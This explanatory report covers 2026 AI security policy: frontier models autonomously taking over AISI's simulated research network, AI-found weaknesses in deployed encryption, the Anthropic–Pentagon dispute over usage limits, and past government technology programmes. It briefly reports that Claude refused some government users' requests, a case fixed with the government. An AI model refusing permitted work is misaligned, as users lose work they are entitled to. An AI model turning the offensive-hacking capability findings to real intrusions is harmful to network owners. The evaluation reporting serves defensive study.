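Britain's AI Security Institute has the most informative public record of this progress. In April Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, a simulated company network that was small and weakly defended. The designers had left a complicated route in, which the model had to find and follow.

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate company, management and research systems, stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

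The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
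| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models did original security research during testing, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier tests.

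Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' standard defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services.

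The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these, since a 15-hour attack gives an alert team time to catch it. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. This makes the result less relevant to a criminal with an ordinary subscription, but not to a state that has its own copy of a model or an arrangement with the developer.

Other test conditions suggest that the models could do even better. The institute did not let people steer them, and thinks larger budgets or better supporting software would improve the results. The NCSC also pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation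 or get past a capable security team.

Tests on real products show less dramatic progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, measured how often models could find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

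The models' price may matter more to a state than their skill. Good human hackers could already break into many networks, but there are few of them and each can work on only a few targets at a time. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

### What public-key encryption rests on

Most hacking exploits mistakes in programs. Code-breaking attacks the mathematics that would protect a message even if every program worked perfectly.

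Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met send each other secrets online. Each person has two linked numbers, a public key that anyone can use to scramble a message to them and a private key that unscrambles it. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so it needs a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse.

RSA, one of the oldest such systems, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. When the product has more than 600 digits, no known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in any useful time. Elliptic-curve systems start from a fixed point on a curve and use a rule to move to another point, repeating the move a secret number of times. The end point is public, but working out the number of moves from it is very hard.

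Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind encryption are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried and failed to solve them, so a model better at mathematics than those people would be a reason to trust the problems less.

Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer could also break both RSA and elliptic curves. Such a computer would use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster, but no existing machine is close to powerful enough. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum standards, that rely on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Two of the most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker sees a position slightly off the grid and must work out which grid point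 it came from.

### The encryption warnings of late 2026

Two separate sets of discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers some results about lattices. Rumours spread, and on 26 November the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that by the weekend people were speculating that RSA itself had been broken.

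An unreleased Claude model found a faster way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to one of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The method beats older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and none of the papers broke RSA. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who reviewed the work, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions in use. That is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, while the other three papers raised its confidence in a less regular type.

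On 2 December the US government issued two statements about encryption already in use. One, from the NSA, was addressed to operators of national security systems, such as military command networks. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some current cryptography. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and said adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read later (quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). It told operators to list where they use vulnerable encryption, replace it, and isolate any equipment they could not fix at once.

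The NSA issued the other statement jointly with the White House's cyber director and the US cybersecurity agency, for a much wider audience. They said that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers, they also predicted that criminals and hostile states would get the same capabilities in time. The statement used "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the administration does.

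The statements differ in emphasis but do not contradict each other. A weakness can be a significant threat to secrets that must last for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. The joint statement also leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets, since it rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Neither statement named the affected systems.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest account so far. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated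 to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

VandeHei (2026) reported the next day, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

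### The request to pause

Reports also differ on what the NSA asked the companies to do. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, describes a request to leave such work to small, tightly defined teams in close contact with the agency. The New York Times reported a request to suspend the research. VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. All three could describe the same request, to stop general work on the subject and let only a few people continue. The request was unusually direct, although the NSA also screens unreleased models more widely (discussed below).

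In their statement, the companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the companies were still running tests. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they did not say whether they had agreed to a pause.

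Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are close to making the same discovery on their own, but weaker if they would have to steal the American work, because each new result would then give them more to steal. The reported request for small teams would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

Browser makers have since given outsiders a clue about which systems are at risk. Google said that after 15 March Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose digital certificates depend on an elliptic curve called P-256, and Mozilla is also moving away from the curve. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to figures in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Several cryptographers had already guessed that P-256 was affected. But Mozilla said it had no inside information,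 and one cryptographer saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today.

The public still does not know how much compute an attack would need, whether it would need a quantum computer, or whether the NSA or a foreign agency already knew about the weaknesses. A government could have found them long ago and kept them secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

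### Why stored intercepts matter

Once a network's owner repairs a flaw, a spy can no longer use it. Code-breaking is different because an agency can record messages it cannot read, keep them for years and decrypt them when it learns how. New encryption protects only messages that people send after they switch to it.

Some of an organisation's secrets are at risk if the years it needs to replace its old encryption, plus the years its secrets must stay secret, add up to more than the years until a rival can break that encryption. A foreign ministry that takes four years to switch and sends messages that must stay secret for 20 is safe only if nobody breaks the old encryption for 24 years, until about 2050.

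Even a short lead in code-breaking could be very valuable. An agency that was the only one able to break an old encryption system for six months might read decades of a rival's messages, and it would still have that information after losing the lead. The number of messages it could read would depend on how much compute each attack took. If every key took a great deal, the United States could break far more of them than China because it has more compute.

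The amount of vulnerable traffic is shrinking. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that more than half of the human traffic through its network already used post-quantum encryption, and Whitehouse put the share for British internet traffic at 70%. This protects the contents of new messages from later decryption. The certificates that prove a website is genuine are a separate problem, because someone who broke them could impersonate a bank from then on, but not retroactively.

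### Patching, spying and the end of the advantage

Most known uses of the American lead have been defensive. Mozilla repaired bugs in Firefox, OpenAI gave defenders a special model, and the companies reported the weaknesses in encryption to the government, which told people to upgrade. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in rivals' networks, but no public evidence shows that it broke into any of them as a result. The public record is bound to understate offensive uses, because agencies hide successful espionage while companies announce their repairs.

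The warning suggests the NSA thought that protecting American systems mattered more than keeping the weaknesses for its own use, or that it did not expect to keep them to itself for long. It could still benefit from them, because organisations abroad will take years to upgrade and the warning did not specify which systems to replace first.

The lead in hacking has been lasting months. In November the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, which would put it roughly level with the frontier of April or May. In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year, even though companies were restricting their models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to CyberScoop. The British institute expects open-weight models may match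 the Astra models at hacking in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

Each new frontier model brings a useful but temporary advantage in hacking, far from the "wonder weapon" that Jim Mitre of RAND described to the Senate. Fixing flaws faster would shorten that advantage further, and the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with them within hours.

Theft could end the edge in code-breaking sooner. A method for breaking a code might fit in a short document, so it could be easier to steal than a frontier model, which is a huge file. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal AI companies' work. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how it designs its AI, according to The Cipher Brief. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reported that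 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge, and officials have not said that a foreign state was involved.

Rediscovery may be even harder to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which suggests that a good enough model doesn't need much luck to find them. Everyone else also now knows from the warnings that there is something to find. VandeHei dates the first private talks with the government to the summer. If the discoveries are about that old, and a Chinese developer is also seven months behind in mathematics, it could make the same discoveries in the first half of 2027. It might take longer if the work needs more compute than Chinese companies can spare.

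OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the same half-year. The US government has moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Britain wants its most important services to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035.

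## Who decides what agencies may do with a company's model?

American agencies now rely on AI companies for the models their staff use and for discoveries, such as the encryption weaknesses that prompted the NSA's December warning. Companies can set conditions on how their models are used. In 2026, a dispute over two such conditions led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a security risk.

### A technology the government cannot replicate

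Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, discuss this dependence in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz ran a Pentagon office for emerging military capabilities. Nguyen writes that the US government is one of the biggest buyers of frontier AI, even though others designed it, officials could not reproduce it themselves, and agencies would now struggle to do without it.

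When governments buy weapons from companies, they usually pay for the development and are often the main buyer. Frontier AI developers instead raise their own money and sell mostly to businesses. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of the company's current annual revenue of more than $65 billion. The Pentagon therefore has little influence over Anthropic as a customer. It has more if it can make its many contractors stop using Anthropic's products.

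Anthropic cannot see what Pentagon users ask Claude on a classified network, or change or shut down the installed copy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To update Claude, the Pentagon has to replace the whole model, after testing the new one with its cloud providers. Anthropic can still write limits into the contract and train a model to refuse certain requests.

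Countries without frontier developers depend on foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Its defence minister said the country would keep all the servers and data. But Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* pointed out that keeping them does not settle who updates the software or what Poland could do if it wanted to leave. France said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

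### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), is the government's main attempt to manage this dependence. It gave agencies until 3 October to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies, and so that another supplier could take over if one dropped out. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. But an agency can only switch suppliers easily if it has built its software to work with more than one model.

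Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, this covers a supplier's technical power over an installed system, and Claude on classified networks seems to comply already. The memorandum does not require companies to permit every lawful use. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had gone further in January by ordering it to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

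The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for critical missions or sharing intelligence about threats, but they must report each one to the White House. The memorandum does not define "pattern of conduct", so agencies have a lot of discretion over which companies to drop.

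The memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But unlawful surveillance was already banned, and the memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public cannot know all the rules agencies now follow.

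Trump's memorandum replaced one that Joe Biden issued in October 2024. Biden's provided for voluntary testing of frontier models at a civilian standards body and called for shared international norms, while Trump's has the security agencies do their own testing and makes reliability a condition of the contract. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum also barred agencies from specific uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Trump's memorandum replaced the associated guidance with general principles.

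The Trump White House said the 2024 memorandum had burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left them dependent on single suppliers. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the new memorandum, since both versions hold people in the chain of command responsible for what AI does. He thinks the new one's main weakness is that many people doubt this administration will follow its own rules.

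### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. The terms for Pentagon users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding that it should.

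In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the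 use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Anthropic's model. He said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. His formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. It applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, as Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed out. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

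Neither side acted as if the break were complete. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon argues that decisions about war belong to elected leaders and the officers who answer to them. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses, part of that authority passes to a company nobody elected. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not wait for such a call. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*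 that a supplier who can withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic says it never wanted a role in military operations. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each of the company's two limits. Anthropic accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for defence, but says today's models are too unreliable for them. It opposes mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal, because it thinks the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

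Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could disappear as models improve, and the military could test whether they have improved enough. Its objection to surveillance would remain, because better models make surveillance more effective. The two sides disagree about who should act when surveillance law is out of date. The Pentagon's position implies that agencies may do whatever Congress has not yet forbidden, while Anthropic's implies that a company may withhold its help until Congress acts.

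Some of the public argument has misstated Anthropic's limits. Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, which is generally friendly to the administration, reported that Anthropic permits weapons development. Both courts described a dispute over only two restrictions.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The courts reached different results but did not directly contradict each other on what the laws mean.

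| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed after 2010 concerns about foreign attacks on supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

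In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence behind the designation. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining reason was that it didn't trust the company, which it attributed partly to Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

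The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the company's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. He also noted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude had refused some government users' requests. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

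Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas rejecting the retaliation claim because of the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. The Pentagon acted against the company only when it refused a contract term.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. So the remaining danger is that a future version might refuse an order. The Pentagon can test for that before installing it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why testing would not be enough. Tests could miss a refusal that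 happens only in rare circumstances, but this limitation applies to any company's model, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests.

The ruling could therefore reach far beyond Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, said contractors would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits. CCIA, a technology trade group, also warned about the uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

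On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argues in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

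For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may still use Anthropic's models. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved security teams across the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. Participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, although Anthropic did not say how many were serious. Even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has reportedly used Mythos. Michael has called that model a separate national security matter because it is good at finding and fixing flaws.

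### What "lawful" covers in surveillance

Limiting agencies to "all lawful uses" of a model still permits a great deal of surveillance, because American law does. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States and compel American companies to help. A special court approves the general procedures each year, and agencies do not need a warrant for each target. They may not target Americans this way, but they do collect Americans' messages to and from the foreigners they target.

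If the NSA is monitoring a foreign engineer who often emails a colleague in Ohio, the colleague's side of the conversation goes into a database too. Under certain rules, an analyst can later search the database for the colleague's name without a warrant. Civil-liberties groups call this a back-door search. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully, and that searching them can reveal plots or show that a foreign spy is targeting an American.

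Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations and browsing habits, and data brokers sell this information. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar records. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice, and that the intelligence community itself has acknowledged that it raises privacy concerns.

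AI changes what agencies can learn from both kinds of data. A broker's file may contain no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office can usually be linked to a particular person. Other records might show that person visiting a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting. An analyst could always assemble such a profile, but only for a few people. As an illustration, if each profile took two hours, 1,000 analysts working 2,000 hours a year could complete a million a year and would need about 270 years to cover every American adult. If a model could do each one for a dollar, covering them all would cost about $270 million. Privacy has depended to a large extent on the cost of labour.

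A language model could also let an analyst search without starting from a person's name. The analyst could ask which people in a collection of messages seem angry about a war, and get a list of people nobody had suspected. Rules about searching for a particular American may not clearly cover a question like that. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

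The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in the appeals court (ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Relying on the word "lawful" is a weak safeguard partly because the government often decides in secret what the word means. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people who sued could not prove that agencies had collected their messages. If few people can get a court to hear such a case, the executive's reading of the law often stands.

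The White House answers that constitutional protections are "non-negotiable", that it will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, and that named officials remain accountable at every level. These assurances address officials who break the rules, but not the complaint that the rules permit too much. Defenders of the government can fairly reply that Congress knows about Section 702 and data brokers and could change the law. They can add that a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because the next supplier can leave the limit out.

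### Freedom of use, good suppliers and public trust

Unrestricted use has real military value for the Pentagon. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone might have to choose its own target or fail, and a military whose supplier forbids this could lose to one without such limits. Surveillance of Americans offers much less advantage over other countries, except in catching foreign spies, and Anthropic already allowed lawful counter-intelligence.

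But the Pentagon did not need to ban Anthropic to get unrestricted use, because other companies were willing to provide it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose them. The ban also served as a warning to other suppliers, but it has not obviously frightened them away, since eight companies made agreements with the Pentagon two months later.

An agency's direct loss when it loses one supplier depends on how far behind the next one is. At the current pace of progress, the best model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model three months behind can. For a rival seven months behind, that factor is about twice as large. The agency's loss is small while several American companies are close together. It would be much larger if one company pulled ahead, which is also when the Pentagon would most want that company's help.

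Horowitz asks how the country benefits if it deprives itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. Losing the talent may be more serious. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. If enough researchers refuse military work, other suppliers' models could suffer too. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened.

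Agencies can also lose intelligence when they lose the public's trust. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme two years later, and American technology companies encrypted more of their traffic. Congress must periodically renew Section 702, so a scandal over the use of AI on Americans' messages could endanger a programme that agencies use mainly against foreigners. An agency could therefore lose more foreign intelligence than it gained from being free to use AI on Americans.

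Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to a company or to the executive branch's reading of the law. He proposes writing the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into legislation, along with the revised rules on autonomous weapons and funding for independent testing. To resolve the dispute with Anthropic, though, Congress would also have to decide which surveillance is unlawful, including whether agencies may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Such a law would apply equally to every supplier's models, and a future administration could not cancel it with a memorandum.

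## Has government involvement sped up technology in the past?

Government involvement has sped up technology most when it supplied something private developers lacked. American agencies mostly buy AI that companies have already decided to build, but a government can also direct research itself, pay for all of it, or promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. The United States has tried all three, and the results include the atomic bomb, the moon landing, and an expensive disappointment in AI.

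### Five programmes compared

| Programme | What the state supplied | What was missing without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | All the money, factories and secrecy | Any commercial market | A working bomb in about three years |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | The goal and nearly all the money | Any commercial market | A moon landing in 1969 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan), 1982–92 | Money and a chosen technical approach | Methods that worked, and later customers | Missed its main goals |
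| Strategic Computing (US), 1983–93 | About $1 billion for research | Methods that worked | Missed its main goals |
| Operation Warp Speed (US), 2020–21 | Advance orders, and money for trials and factories | Companies willing to produce vaccines before trials ended | A first vaccine in about seven months |

The atomic bomb and the moon landing are the easiest cases to judge, because nobody but the government was going to pay for them. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Its managers did not know which method of making the explosive material would work, so they built huge plants for several at once. A company watching its costs would have tried one method at a time. Apollo had a goal anyone could check, to land a man on the moon and bring him back before 1970, and engineers already understood most of the physics.

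The two AI programmes of the 1980s also had government money and ambitious goals. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that could reason and hold a conversation. Its engineers committed early to logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. They also designed special hardware for it. The machines worked, but few people wanted them because ordinary commercial chips improved so fast. Nobody could write enough rules to cover everyday conversation.

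The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing partly in response to the Japanese project. It wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at low speed, but shadows could cause errors. The programme produced some useful computer hardware, but not the machine intelligence DARPA had hoped for. Today's neural networks need far more data and compute than anyone had in the 1980s, so a bigger budget would probably not have made either project succeed. A national AI project now would start with methods that work, but it could run into the same problem if superintelligence needed an idea nobody has had yet.

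Operation Warp Speed is the closest precedent for working through private companies. Vaccine makers usually wait for trial results before they build production lines, because many vaccines fail. The US government took over that risk by ordering doses in advance. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so the programme could succeed even if some failed. But Pfizer, which won the first American authorisation in December 2020, received no American money for development, only an advance order worth $1.95 billion. The programme therefore probably did more to increase the supply of vaccines than to speed up the science.

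### Why the successes stand out

People remember the Manhattan Project much better than the Fifth Generation, which makes governments' record look better than it is. More systematic lists have the same bias. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, divides 35 past American innovations into those the government led and those that were purely private. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses. It led only 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past AI advances.

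These percentages show who led the successful projects, not how often each kind of project succeeds. Suppose a government leads 100 risky projects, of which 10 succeed, and companies lead 10, of which 5 succeed. The government would have led two-thirds of the successes, even though the companies' projects succeeded five times as often.

### What wartime research left behind

The atomic bomb was only part of the American research effort in the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed 2,254 contracts with companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. They covered radar, jet propulsion, early computing, mass-produced penicillin and much else. MIT, which ran the main radar laboratory, said afterwards that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was judging its own work, but few people doubt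 that the war sped up the development of radar.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, asked whether the effects lasted. They treated each combination of a county and a technology as a cluster, measured the share of its 1940s patents that came from OSRD research, and compared how many patents the clusters produced each year from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, the clusters that later got more OSRD money were growing no faster than the others, which suggests that officials had not simply chosen places that were about to grow quickly. Officials chose projects mostly for their military value, and some failed, including an attempt to make synthetic penicillin.

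By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards, but by 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level. New firms had started in the funded places and others had moved there, so this growth did not depend on continued government money.

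Some of these gains may have been other places' losses, since researchers came to Boston from all over the country. But after the war American patenting also pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, so the national total probably rose too. Foreign countries are an imperfect comparison, because the war had damaged Britain and France far more than the United States.

OSRD also started from a low base. Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, so $9 billion made a large difference. The same sum would cover only three or four days of the world's current capital spending on AI.

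### Does public money draw in private money?

A government adds little if it pays for research that companies would have done anyway. It can even reduce private research by hiring engineers that companies need, which economists call crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money makes private projects worthwhile, for example by paying for a laboratory that a company can also use for its own products.

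*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) looked for both effects in 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, and in French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so simply comparing industries would be misleading. The study therefore used changes in defence spending caused by wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When a country's defence research budget rises, aerospace gets much more money and textiles get hardly any, whether or not either industry is doing well.

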